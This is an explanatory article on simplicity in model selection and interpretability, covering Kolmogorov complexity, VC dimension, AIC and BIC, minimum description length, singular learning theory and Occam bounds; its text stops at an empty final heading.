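# Simplicity in Model Selection and the Formal Limits of Interpretability

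## What do "simple", "interpretable" and "model selection" mean?

Model selection is the task of choosing which of several candidate descriptions of a body of data to use. When more than one fits, statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually choose the simpler one, a habit called Occam's razor after the fourteenth-century friar William of Ockham. Many people also expect a simple model to be more interpretable, meaning easier to understand, which is useful because a doctor or a loan applicant may want to know how a model reached its output. Researchers use both "simple" and "interpretable" in several senses, and whether simplicity helps prediction or understanding depends on which senses they use.

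### Hypotheses, fit and overfitting

A hypothesis is one rule that assigns an output to every possible input. Suppose measurements at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give the values 0.2, 0.9, 2.1, 2.8, 4.1 and 4.9. The true trend is y = x, and the rest is measurement noise. The best-fitting straight line (by least squares) misses every point, but always by less than 0.2. A polynomial of degree five has six coefficients, enough to pass through all six points exactly. But at x = 6, the line predicts about 5.9 and the polynomial predicts −2.4. The polynomial's error is smaller between the measured points, but still present. At x = 0.5, the trend is 0.5, while the line gives 0.57 and the polynomial gives 0.23.

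The polynomial has a lower training error, which is the error on the data used to choose it, but a higher error on new data. This is called overfitting. The polynomial has fitted the noise in the training data, and the noise in new data will be different. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) gives the standard definitions for yes/no outputs. The training error is the fraction of the sample that the hypothesis labels wrongly. The error on new data, called the risk, is the probability that the hypothesis mislabels a new case from the same source. A learner can compute the training error but can only estimate the risk, because nobody knows the probability distribution that produces the cases.

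A hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses from which a learning method may choose. All straight lines form one class, and all polynomials of degree up to five form a larger class that contains it. In this example, model selection means choosing between the two classes before fitting the coefficients to the data. The word "model" can be confusing because machine-learning researchers often use it for a single hypothesis, as Sterkenburg notes, while statisticians tend to use it for a whole class. It is safer to say "hypothesis class" for the set and keep "model" for a trained system, such as a neural network or a decision tree.

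### An example with ten inputs

There are infinitely many curves, which makes them awkward to count. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) instead uses functions that take n binary inputs and return one binary output. With n = 10, such a function could approve or refuse a loan based on a form with ten boxes to tick.

There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to fill in the form. A complete table of decisions needs one bit for each, or 1,024 bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1 independently of the others, so there are 2^1024 different functions, a number with 309 digits.

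If a learner sees the correct decisions for 100 different forms, the other 924 entries of the table remain open. 2^924 functions then fit the sample with no error, so the learner cannot use training error to choose among them. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the data equally well. A preference for simplicity is one such bias.

### Three measures of simplicity

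The oldest way to measure simplicity is to count parameters, the numbers that a learner can adjust. A straight line has two and a polynomial of degree five has six. Parameters are easy to count, and several standard selection criteria penalize each additional one. One possible rule for the loan form gives each box a weight, adds up the weights of the ticked boxes and approves the loan when the sum reaches a threshold. This rule has eleven parameters.

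Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. Unlike the number of adjustable parameters, it applies naturally to a single hypothesis. "Approve if box 3 is ticked" is short in any ordinary programming language, while a function with no pattern may have no description much shorter than its table. The theoretical version of this measure is Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that produces the object or, for a function, computes the right output for every input. No general procedure can compute K, so in practice people work with upper bounds. A program can always contain a function's table and look up the answer, so K for the loan form is at most 1,024 bits plus a constant for the lookup instructions.

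Very few functions have programs much shorter than that. There are fewer than 2^1014 programs shorter than 1,014 bits, and each computes at most one function, so fewer than one in 1,024 of the possible functions has such a program. The same argument is usually made about strings of bits, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the general result that fewer than one string in 2^c has a description more than c bits shorter than itself.

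K depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, limits the damage. For any two suitable languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for language A written in language B. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest A-program for x gives a B-program that produces x. The B-program is longer than the A-program by the length of the interpreter (plus a little punctuation), which does not depend on x. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the larger of the two overheads. The word "suitable" excludes some contrived languages. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* describes a universal machine that accepts the programs of other machines only when they are rewritten as long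 runs of 1s. The overhead of using that machine grows with the program, so the theorem fails for it.

A fixed constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it may matter for small ones. Kolmogorov expected the estimates from reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). A few hundred bits is a large part of a 1,024-bit table. For the loan form, the theorem alone is not enough to determine which of two functions is simpler, and researchers still dispute whether any language should be the standard.

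The third measure, VC dimension, is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis and applies only to hypothesis classes. A set of m inputs can be labeled yes or no in 2^m ways. A class shatters the set if, for each of these labelings, it contains a hypothesis that produces it. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter, and it is infinite if the class can shatter arbitrarily large sets. For example, straight lines that divide a plane into a yes side and a no side can shatter three points that do not lie on one line, but they cannot shatter any set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. A class with a high VC dimension can fit almost anything, including noise, so a low value counts as a kind of simplicity.

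In the loan example, the class of all functions has VC dimension 1,024, since it can label all the forms in every possible way. The class of twenty rules that each copy or reverse one box has VC dimension at most 4, because labeling five forms in every possible way would take 32 different rules. The weighted-sum rules, with their eleven parameters, have VC dimension 11.

### Where the measures disagree

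That last match is typical of linear rules. Hardt and Recht (2021) observe in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that VC dimension tends to grow with the number of parameters in many families of models. The standard exception is the class of sine curves, in which a hypothesis labels a number x "yes" when sin(ax) is positive and "no" otherwise. This class has infinite VC dimension with only one parameter, a.

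We can give any labels to any number of the points 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on by encoding the labels in a. We write them as digits after the binary point, with 0 for yes and 1 for no, add a final 1, and call the resulting fraction t. Then we set a = 2πt. Each doubling of x moves the digits of t one place to the left, and the sine is positive if the first digit after the binary point is now 0 and negative if it is 1. For example, to label 1, 2 and 4 as yes, no, yes, we use t = 0.0101 in binary, or 5/16, so a is 5π/8. The sines of a, 2a and 4a are then about 0.92, −0.71 and 1. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the same shifting of digits to prove that a class with one adjustable angle has infinite VC dimension.

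Infinite VC dimension requires only that, for each size, some set of that many points can take every labeling, so sine curves can have it and still fail to fit some data. The proof can choose convenient points. *Structure of universal formulas* (2023) shows that no sine curve of this kind produces the signs + + + − + on evenly spaced points. For three neighboring points at spacing v, the two outer values sum to 2cos(av) times the middle value, so cos(av) would have to be positive for the first three signs and negative for the last three.

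The parameter a is one number, but it can have a great many digits, which encode the labels and add to the description length. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) gives a smooth one-parameter formula that reproduces any data set, including drawings of animals and a voice recording. By parameter count, only a model with no parameters is simpler. But for 1,000 data points at 8 bits each, the parameter needs about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits, so the formula stores the data without compressing them. Boué finds that it predicts nothing about the points that come next.

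A low VC dimension also doesn't guarantee a short description. A hypothesis class that contains only one patternless table for the loan form has VC dimension 0, because it cannot label even a single form in two ways, but the table still takes about 1,024 bits to write down. Sterkenburg accepts VC dimension as a reasonable measure of the simplicity of classes but denies that we can infer anything from it about the simplicity of an individual hypothesis. This matters for interpretability because someone who asks for an explanation is usually asking about one particular model.

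### Three senses of "interpretable"

"Interpretable" is less well defined than "simple". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers regularly called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the meanings he could infer did not agree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined. However, three senses of the word are precise enough to support measurements or theorems.

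On one view, a model is interpretable if it has a short description. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) counts a function as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is at most k bits, where k stands for how much a human mind can take in. The mathematics does not support this assumption about people, since a very short program can still be baffling to read.

A second sense depends on what a person can do with the model. Lipton calls a model simulatable if someone can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. A decision tree for the loan form that asks about all ten boxes has 1,024 end points, too many for anyone to keep in mind, but any single applicant's decision takes only ten questions. Lipton therefore allows for two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the work per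 prediction. Under either version, no type of model is inherently interpretable, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very deep tree. Experimenters who need a working definition tend to limit model size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, for example, caps the depth of its decision trees.

The third sense comes from the theory of computation. Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if a computer needs fundamentally less work to answer that question for models in the first class. Suppose a loan form has ten boxes, and a model approves the loan exactly when box 1 is ticked and at least one other box is empty. One question is what smallest change would reverse a decision. An applicant who ticked nothing needs to tick only box 1. Another question is which boxes are enough to guarantee the decision.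 For the same applicant, the empty box 1 guarantees refusal, whatever the other nine contain. A third question is how many of the 512 forms with box 1 ticked the model approves, and the answer is 511.

With ten inputs, a computer can answer all of these questions by going through the whole table. Each further input doubles the table, so at 100 inputs it has more than 10^30 entries. A question counts as easy to answer here if some method answers it without such a search, in time that grows only moderately with the size of the model and its input. Barceló and colleagues claim only that this notion can be compared with common opinion about which models are easy to understand, not that it is the right notion of interpretability.

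Some questions about a model can be computationally intractable even when the model is widely considered interpretable. Generalized additive models, which add up separate functions of each input, have a good reputation for interpretability because each function can be plotted. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that some questions about these models are intractable under standard assumptions about computation. When the functions are neural networks and the inputs are continuous, it is intractable even to check that a given set of inputs guarantees the prediction.

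### Explanation and fidelity

An explanation is a description of a model meant to help someone understand or predict it. It may concern a single decision, as in the loan applicant's questions, or the whole model. Rao uses the second kind and treats an explanation as another function that approximates the original and is simple enough to count as interpretable.

Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches the model over a stated set of inputs. Suppose we explain the loan model by the rule "approve if box 1 is ticked". The rule is wrong about one form in 1,024, so its fidelity is 99.9% if all forms are weighted equally. If half of the applicants tick every box, its fidelity over actual applicants drops to 50%, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed. Rao separates the average error, which depends on how often each input occurs, from the worst-case error, which is the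 largest disagreement on any input. By the worst-case standard the rule fails completely, because it gets one form wrong.

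## How do model-selection methods reward simplicity?

Most model-selection methods measure how badly each hypothesis class fits the data, add a penalty for complexity, and choose the class with the lowest total. Some are designed to predict new data accurately, and others to find the true class, meaning the smallest candidate class that contains the process that generated the data. These two goals can lead to different choices from the same data.

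### AIC and BIC

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both start from likelihood, which is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the observed data. Let L be the highest likelihood that any hypothesis in a class achieves, d the number of parameters and n the number of data points. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, give the formulas as

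AIC = −2 ln L + 2d

BIC = −2 ln L + d ln n.

The method selects the class with the lowest value. For curves with bell-shaped noise, −2 ln L equals n ln(RSS/n) plus a constant that is the same for every class. RSS, the residual sum of squares, is the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the curve and the data.

Suppose a 3-parameter curve and a 6-parameter curve are candidates for 100 data points.

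| | 3 parameters | 6 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | 120 | 110 |
| Fit term, 100 ln(RSS/100) | 18.2 | 9.5 |
| AIC | 24.2 | 21.5 |
| BIC | 32.0 | 37.2 |

The curve with three extra parameters improves the fit term by 8.7. Those parameters add 6 to the AIC penalty and 13.8 to the BIC penalty, so AIC selects that curve and BIC selects the simpler one.

The AIC penalty comes from estimating the loss on new data. In large samples, an unneeded parameter lowers −2 ln L by about 1 on average, because it fits some of the noise. It also raises −2 ln L on a fresh sample of the same size by about 1 on average. The penalty of 2 per parameter accounts for both effects.

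This correction is right on average, but the gain from fitting noise varies from sample to sample. Three unneeded parameters improve the fit term by more than AIC's penalty of 6 in about 11% of large samples, so AIC sometimes selects too large a class no matter how much data is collected. With BIC's threshold of 13.8, this happens in only about 0.3% of samples, and the share falls toward zero as n grows. If the extra parameters describe something real, BIC will select the larger class given enough data, because the improvement in fit grows in proportion to n and the penalty only with ln n. With 200 data points and the same average errors, the improvement would be 17.4 and the penalty 15.9, so BIC would also select the larger curve.

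Several other criteria differ only in the size of the penalty. The Hannan–Quinn criterion adds slightly more than 2 ln ln n per parameter, or at least 9.2 for the three extra parameters here, so it narrowly selects the curve with fewer parameters. A version of AIC for small samples raises the penalty difference from 6 to 6.8, which leaves AIC's choice unchanged.

### Bayesian evidence and the Occam factor

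The BIC penalty approximates a Bayesian calculation that has no separate penalty term. The evidence for a hypothesis class, also called its marginal likelihood, is the average likelihood of its hypotheses, weighted by the prior:

evidence = ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ) dθ,

where θ stands for the parameters. A flexible class spreads its prior weight over many settings. Most of them fit the data badly and pull the average down.

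Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. One model class contains only the fair coin, and the other contains every possible bias, with equal prior weight on each. The best-fitting bias, 0.6, makes the observed sequence 7.5 times as probable as the fair coin does. But the sequence's average probability over all biases is 0.12 times that peak, so the evidence for the flexible class is about 0.91 times the evidence for the fair coin. The factor of 0.12, called the Occam factor, is roughly the share of the prior range that remains plausible after seeing the data.

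As the number of data points n grows, the plausible range of each parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For d parameters, the plausible volume shrinks in proportion to n^(−d/2), and taking −2 ln of this gives the BIC penalty, d ln n. Ding and colleagues show that the prior affects only a constant term in the large-sample limit. In small samples, the prior can matter a great deal. Making a parameter's prior range ten times wider without adding any settings that fit the data reduces the evidence by a factor of ten.

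### Minimum description length

The minimum description length principle treats model selection as data compression, so the best explanation of the data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. Users fix a code in advance and compare description lengths in that code. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace the principle to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen.

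Rissanen's original version, the two-part code, first describes a hypothesis H and then describes the data D with the help of H:

total length = length(H) + length(D given H).

The second length is −log₂ of the probability that H gives to the data. The fair coin needs no further description and encodes the 100 tosses in 100 bits. A bias of 0.6 encodes them in 97.1 bits, but the sender must also state the bias. Picking it from the 101 possible fractions of heads takes 6.7 bits, for a total of 103.8. Picking it from the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 takes 3.5 bits, for a total of 100.6. The fair coin has the shorter total in both cases, though by only 0.6 bits in the second.

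Stating a parameter more precisely takes more bits, but improves the fit only up to the precision the data can support. The best spacing between allowed parameter values shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so each parameter takes about ½ log₂ n bits to state. This is the same as the BIC penalty, apart from the units and the factor of 2 in BIC's definition.

The choice of spacing for a finite sample is partly arbitrary, and *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* accordingly treats this as a crude version in need of refinement. One refinement is the normalized maximum likelihood code. It gives each possible data set a probability proportional to the highest likelihood that the class can achieve on it:

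p(data) = L(data) / (sum of L over all possible data sets).

The penalty is the logarithm of the denominator. It is large when the class can fit many different data sets well, so it measures flexibility without counting parameters. For the coin, the penalty is 3.7 bits and the total is 100.8 bits. According to *Theory as data compression* (2026), this code has the smallest possible worst-case excess length over the best-fitting hypothesis. The denominator is infinite for many ordinary classes, including bell curves with an unknown mean, so Grünwald and Roos let the user weight the parameter settings to make it finite. They also count Bayesian evidence as a description length, which is 100.1 bits for the flexible coin class.

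Counting bits instead of parameters also matters for neural networks. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a network could in principle store a whole body of text in one weight, much as Boué's one-parameter formula stores a data set.

### Structural risk minimization

Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed structural risk minimization for yes/no predictions, with VC dimension as the measure of simplicity. The user lists hypothesis classes H₁, H₂ and so on, each with a finite VC dimension Vᵢ, and gives each class a weight wᵢ so that the weights add up to at most 1. The method then selects the hypothesis with the lowest value of

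training error + c √((Vᵢ − ln wᵢ − ln δ)/n),

where c is a constant and δ is the probability of failure that the user will accept. A hypothesis that belongs to several classes gets the smallest of their penalties.

Sterkenburg explains that the penalty comes from a bound on risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in every listed class has a risk no higher than its training error plus the penalty. The weights divide δ, the permitted failure probability, among the classes. The method minimizes this upper bound on the risk, so its aim is prediction.

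For two equally weighted classes with VC dimensions 3 and 10, 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and, for illustration, c = 1, the penalties are 0.082 and 0.117. The larger class is therefore selected only if its training error is at least 3.5 percentage points lower. With 100,000 examples, a difference of 0.35 points would be enough.

The guarantee holds for any sample size and any distribution, as long as the examples are drawn independently from that distribution. But it is a worst-case bound, and Sterkenburg notes that for many classes only loose upper bounds on the VC dimension are available. The user also decides how to divide the hypotheses into classes, so it would take a separate argument to show that the bound justifies a preference for simplicity.

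### Cross-validation

Cross-validation rewards simplicity without an explicit penalty, because a class that overfits does badly on data left out of the fit. In k-fold cross-validation, the user splits the data into k equal parts, fits each candidate class to all but one part, and measures the error on the part left out. The user repeats this for each part, chooses the class with the lowest average error, and refits it to all the data. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the case k = n. The procedure needs neither a likelihood nor a parameter count, so it works for almost any learning method.

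Cross-validation is usually used for prediction, but how strongly it favors simplicity depends on how the data are split. Ding and colleagues report that leave-one-out cross-validation behaves like AIC in large samples, so it would probably select the 6-parameter curve in the earlier example. If the validation set is much larger than the training set, cross-validation behaves like BIC. An unneeded parameter adds more prediction error when the training set is small, and a large validation set measures that added error precisely.

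Bayesian evidence has a similar interpretation. *A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty* (2024) describes it as equivalent to an average over exhaustive cross-validation, in which every possible subset of the data serves as the validation set. For the coin, the evidence is the product of 100 successive predictions, the first of which uses no data. A flexible class predicts poorly until it has enough data, and the evidence includes those poor early predictions.

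### Good prediction or the true class?

Statisticians call a method consistent if the probability that it selects the true class approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. BIC is consistent when the true class is among the candidates, and AIC generally isn't. When no candidate contains the true process, this definition doesn't apply, and AIC tends to predict better than BIC.

Ding and colleagues simulated this with autoregressions, which predict each value in a time series from a fixed number of earlier values, called the order. They generated 100 series of 500 values from each of three processes and used each criterion to choose an order of up to 15. In the table, efficiency is the lowest excess prediction error of any candidate divided by that of the selected one, so 1 is perfect. The average selected order is in brackets.

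| Process behind the data | AIC | BIC | Bridge criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 3 | 0.78 (3.95) | 0.99 (3.01) | 0.93 (3.29) |
| No finite order | 0.77 (9.34) | 0.56 (5.39) | 0.76 (9.29) |
| Order 10 | 0.71 (6.99) | 0.55 (4.02) | 0.67 (6.61) |

BIC did almost perfectly when the true order was 3, but it chose orders too low for good prediction in the other two cases. The true class is also not always the best one to use. In the order-10 case, 500 values were too few to estimate all ten coefficients well, and a smaller class predicted better.

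The bridge criterion has a penalty close to BIC's for small classes and a lighter one for large classes. It came close to the better of the two older criteria in all three cases, but no method can combine all their strengths. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) cites a 2005 proof by Yang that, in regression problems, a consistent method cannot also have a worst-case prediction error that shrinks at the fastest possible rate. The bridge criterion meets a weaker standard, in which the process stays fixed as the sample grows instead of being the worst one for each sample size. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) improves the prediction rate of Bayesian selection while keeping its consistency.

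The choice between AIC and BIC therefore depends on what the model is for. A medical researcher deciding which genes to examine in an expensive follow-up study has reason to use BIC, because AIC may include genes whose effects are too small to confirm. Someone who only needs forecasts can use AIC and tolerate a few unneeded variables.

### Why parameter counting fails for neural networks

The derivation of the d ln n penalty assumes that different parameter settings give different hypotheses and that the loss rises in every direction from the best setting. Neural networks violate both assumptions. For example, if a unit's output weights are all zero, its input weights can take any values without changing what the network computes. Statisticians call hypothesis classes that satisfy the assumptions regular, and classes like neural networks singular.

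A very small linear network computes y = abx, where a and b are its two weights. Only the product ab affects the output, so the network can represent exactly the same lines as y = sx. That model has one parameter, but BIC still penalizes the network for two.

Suppose the true slope is 0 and all weights lie between −1 and 1. The excess loss is proportional to s² for the one-parameter version and to a²b² for the network. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses these two functions to show how the volume of nearly optimal settings depends on redundancy. With a tolerance of 0.0001, s² is within tolerance for 1% of the possible values of s. An ordinary two-parameter bowl, a² + b², is within tolerance on only 0.008% of the square of possible weights. But a²b² is within tolerance on 5.6% of the square, because a can take any value if b is close to 0, and vice versa. By this measure, the network's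 second weight makes good settings easier to find.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the parameter count with the rate at which this volume shrinks. Let V(ε) be the share of prior weight on settings whose excess loss is at most ε. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where C is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means that good settings are more plentiful. A regular class with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1. The function a²b² has λ = ½ and m = 2.

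Watanabe proved that, under certain regularity conditions,

−ln(evidence) = nLₙ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded remainder,

where Lₙ is the average loss of the best setting on the sample. The logic is that of the Occam factor. With n data points, a learner can tell hypotheses apart down to an excess loss of about 1/n. The penalty is therefore −ln V(1/n), which gives the terms in λ and m. On BIC's scale it is about 2λ ln n, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. Levine adds that the expected prediction error of a Bayesian learner, beyond the unavoidable error, is approximately λ/n.

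Unlike the parameter count d, the learning coefficient λ depends on the true process as well as the hypothesis class, so it can't be determined from a network's design alone. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists exact results for deep linear networks and some three-layer networks, but gives only upper bounds for other three-layer networks. A modified criterion called sBIC uses such results in place of the parameter count. Another, WBIC, needs no formula for λ because it averages the loss over randomly drawn parameter settings, with a deliberately weak preference for settings that fit well. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) recommends BIC for regular classes and WBIC for singular ones.

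The theorem describes Bayesian learning, which averages over all settings. But engineers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts one setting step by step to reduce the loss. Levine considers it an open question whether gradient descent also favors solutions with a small λ, so the theory doesn't yet explain why trained networks often predict well after fitting their data perfectly.

### Learning coefficients as description lengths

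*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects λ to minimum description length. It proves that there is a two-part code whose length exceeds that of an ideal code, based on the true distribution, by λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n plus a bounded remainder. The proof places a grid over the probability distributions that the class can represent, rather than over the parameters. A distribution gets a short codeword if many parameter settings come close to it. The code therefore uses no bits to distinguish between settings that represent the same distribution.

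Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether λ predicts how far a real network can be compressed, using Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They estimated a local version of λ, for the region around the trained weights, and then rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. In theory, the number of bits needed per weight is about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε), where ε is the permitted rise in loss. The measured precision rose almost linearly with the estimated λ over much of training (R² of about 0.98), although the fits left out some stages of training. The estimates are sensitive to the estimation settings, and the true λ of these networks is unknown. The researchers treat the compression results as an independent check on the estimates.

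Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, link λ to the description of data by arbitrary programs. The Solomonoff distribution M gives a string the probability that a universal computer, fed random bits as its program, produces output beginning with that string. Short programs contribute most, so −ln M measures description length. They proved that for data from a suitable source

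−ln M(data) ≤ nLₙ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded remainder.

The remainder includes the length of the hypothesis class's description, which does not grow with the data. The proof uses a single program that picks a region of parameter space at random, narrows it as the output grows, and generates data from the current region. The t-th piece of data adds an error of at most 1/t² to the log probability, and these errors sum to less than π²/6. The program's probability for any data set therefore stays within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian evidence.

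This is only an upper bound on the data's complexity. A different program might describe the same data in far fewer bits, so a large λ doesn't prove that the data are complex.

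## Is there a proof that simpler models predict better?

People often cite one theorem as proof that simpler models predict better. It shows that a hypothesis that fits enough examples will probably predict well if it comes from a small enough class. One way to get a small class is to allow only hypotheses with short descriptions, because there are few short descriptions. But the proof uses only the size of the class, so it works equally well for a small class of very complicated hypotheses.

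### The Occam bound

The theorem comes from *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987). It uses a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, in which a learner aims to be "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" means that the risk is at most a small number ε, and "probably" means that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The learner fixes a finite hypothesis class H before seeing any data. It then receives m examples, drawn independently from one distribution and labeled without error by some true rule. It picks any hypothesis in H that fits them all. The proof has four steps.

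1. Call a hypothesis bad if its risk is above ε. A bad hypothesis labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so a bad hypothesis fits all m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| e^(−εm).
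4. This is no more than δ if

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, every bad hypothesis has probably made at least one mistake. So any hypothesis that still fits all the examples has a risk of at most ε, however the learner chose it.

For 2^100 hypotheses, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 20 × (69.3 + 4.6), or 1,479 examples. A single hypothesis would need 93, and each doubling of the number of hypotheses adds about 14. The 1% failure probability applies to the procedure before the data arrive, so it doesn't mean that the chosen hypothesis has a 99% chance of being good.

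Simplicity matters here because few hypotheses have short descriptions. Fewer than 2^100 descriptions are shorter than 100 bits, so 1,479 examples are enough for any hypothesis that has one. For the class of all 2^1024 functions on the ten-box loan form, the formula gives 14,288 examples, although there are only 1,024 different forms.

Finding the shortest hypothesis that fits is computationally intractable for some classes, but Blumer and colleagues required only a nearly shortest one. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) give the definition in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*. If the true rule has a description of ℓ bits, an Occam algorithm finds a hypothesis that fits all m examples and takes at most ℓ^c m^α bits, where c is at least 1 and α is at least 0 but less than 1. Its running time must also grow only moderately with the sample size.

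The condition on α lets the description grow, but more slowly than the sample. Eventually εm exceeds the logarithm of the number of permitted hypotheses, and the bound applies. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* (Li, Tromp and Vitányi, 2003) gives an explicit sample size. For a true rule of 100 bits, with c = 1 and the same ε and δ as before, it is about 2,800 examples if α = 0 and 7.7 million if α = ½. A learner that merely stores its examples needs a number of bits proportional to m, which corresponds to α = 1, so there is no guarantee.

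### Infinite classes and the fundamental theorem

The union bound is useless for an infinite class, such as straight-line boundaries in a plane. But an infinite class may produce only some of the possible labelings of a finite sample. By Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension 3 can produce at most 166,751 of the 2^100 possible labelings of 100 points. Proofs for infinite classes compare the sample with an imagined second sample, so they only have to count labelings of a finite set.

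Blumer and colleagues published this version in 1989. For a class with VC dimension d, any hypothesis that fits all the examples probably has a risk of at most ε if

m ≥ max((4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε)).

For lines in the plane, this gives 3,851 examples. For the loan form's weighted-sum rules, which have VC dimension 11, it gives 14,120. The loan form has only ten yes/no inputs, so the class is finite and the simpler bound also applies. Li, Tromp and Vitányi note that log₂ |H| is then at most ten times the VC dimension, so there are at most 2^110 such rules and 1,618 examples are enough. The VC bound is looser here, but it also covers infinite classes.

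Both bounds assume that some hypothesis in the class fits the data perfectly. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning drops this assumption and allows noisy labels. The learner now aims for a risk close to the lowest in the class. Sterkenburg states the theorem as an equivalence between four properties of a hypothesis class:

- The VC dimension of the class is finite.
- With enough examples, the training error of every hypothesis in the class is probably close to its risk. This property is called uniform convergence.
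- With enough examples, some learning method will probably find a hypothesis with a risk close to the lowest in the class.
- Choosing the hypothesis with the lowest training error is such a method.

How many examples are "enough" depends on the class but not on the distribution.

An example shows why uniform convergence makes learning possible. Suppose every hypothesis has a training error within 0.02 of its risk, and the best hypothesis has a risk of 0.10. Its training error is then at most 0.12. The learner chooses a hypothesis with a training error no higher than that, so the chosen hypothesis has a risk of at most 0.14.

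The number of examples needed is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², up to constant factors. This is both an upper and a lower bound, so a guarantee that holds for every distribution requires a class of finite VC dimension, and a class of lower dimension requires less data.

### Small classes and simple hypotheses

The computer scientist Judea Pearl derived related results in 1978 and pointed out that they did not depend on simplicity, because any equally large set of hypotheses, however complicated, would have given the same results.

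A loan form with twenty yes/no boxes can be filled in 1,048,576 ways, so a rule for deciding loans is a table of 1,048,576 decisions. Suppose T is one such table, written in 0s and 1s, that has no pattern and therefore no short description. Each rule with a description shorter than 100 bits has a scrambled version, which reverses the rule's decision wherever T contains a 1. The scrambled rules are all extremely complicated, because combining a short description of one with the original rule would give a short description of T. But there are exactly as many scrambled rules as short ones, so the Occam bound again requires 1,479 examples.

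A learner will almost certainly find nothing that fits if it uses the scrambled class when the real decisions follow a short rule, or the short rules when the decisions follow a scrambled one. The bound applies once a learner has found a hypothesis that fits, so it does not help in choosing between the two classes beforehand.

Shalizi (2010) gives a similar example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*. Shalizi numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m no larger than the number of examples. With 200 examples there are 46 such rules, and the probability that any rule among them with an error rate of 5% or more fits every example is below 0.2%. The largest of these numbers has more than 10^458 binary digits. The formula is a short description of the numbers, but Shalizi adds that a random, equally sparse set of rules would work just as well.

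The learner must also fix the class in advance. Otherwise it could look at 93 examples, write down a table that agrees with them and has arbitrary entries elsewhere, and call that table the whole class. The formula for a single hypothesis, which guarantees a risk of at most 5%, would not apply to this table. The formula assumes that a bad hypothesis has less than a 1% chance of fitting the data, but the table was certain to fit because the learner built it from the data.

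The computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued in the late 1990s that people confuse two versions of Occam's razor. He accepted the first version, that we should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that predict equally well, because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second version is that we should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses with the same training error, because it is likely to predict better. He rejected this as a general principle, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorems, by which no learner beats the others on average over all possible problems. He also made the same point as Pearl about the Occam bound. If we choose a small class of hypotheses before seeing the data and one of them fits, we can trust that hypothesis, but the theorem doesn't specify how to choose the class.

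Experiments have produced conflicting results. Sterkenburg cites two studies from the 1990s that support Domingos, but Esmeir and Markovitch, in *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, sampled decision trees that fit the training data in many real-world domains and report convincing evidence that the smaller trees are the better choice. These results concern the problems the researchers tested, and the Occam bound could be true either way.

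### Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" algorithm

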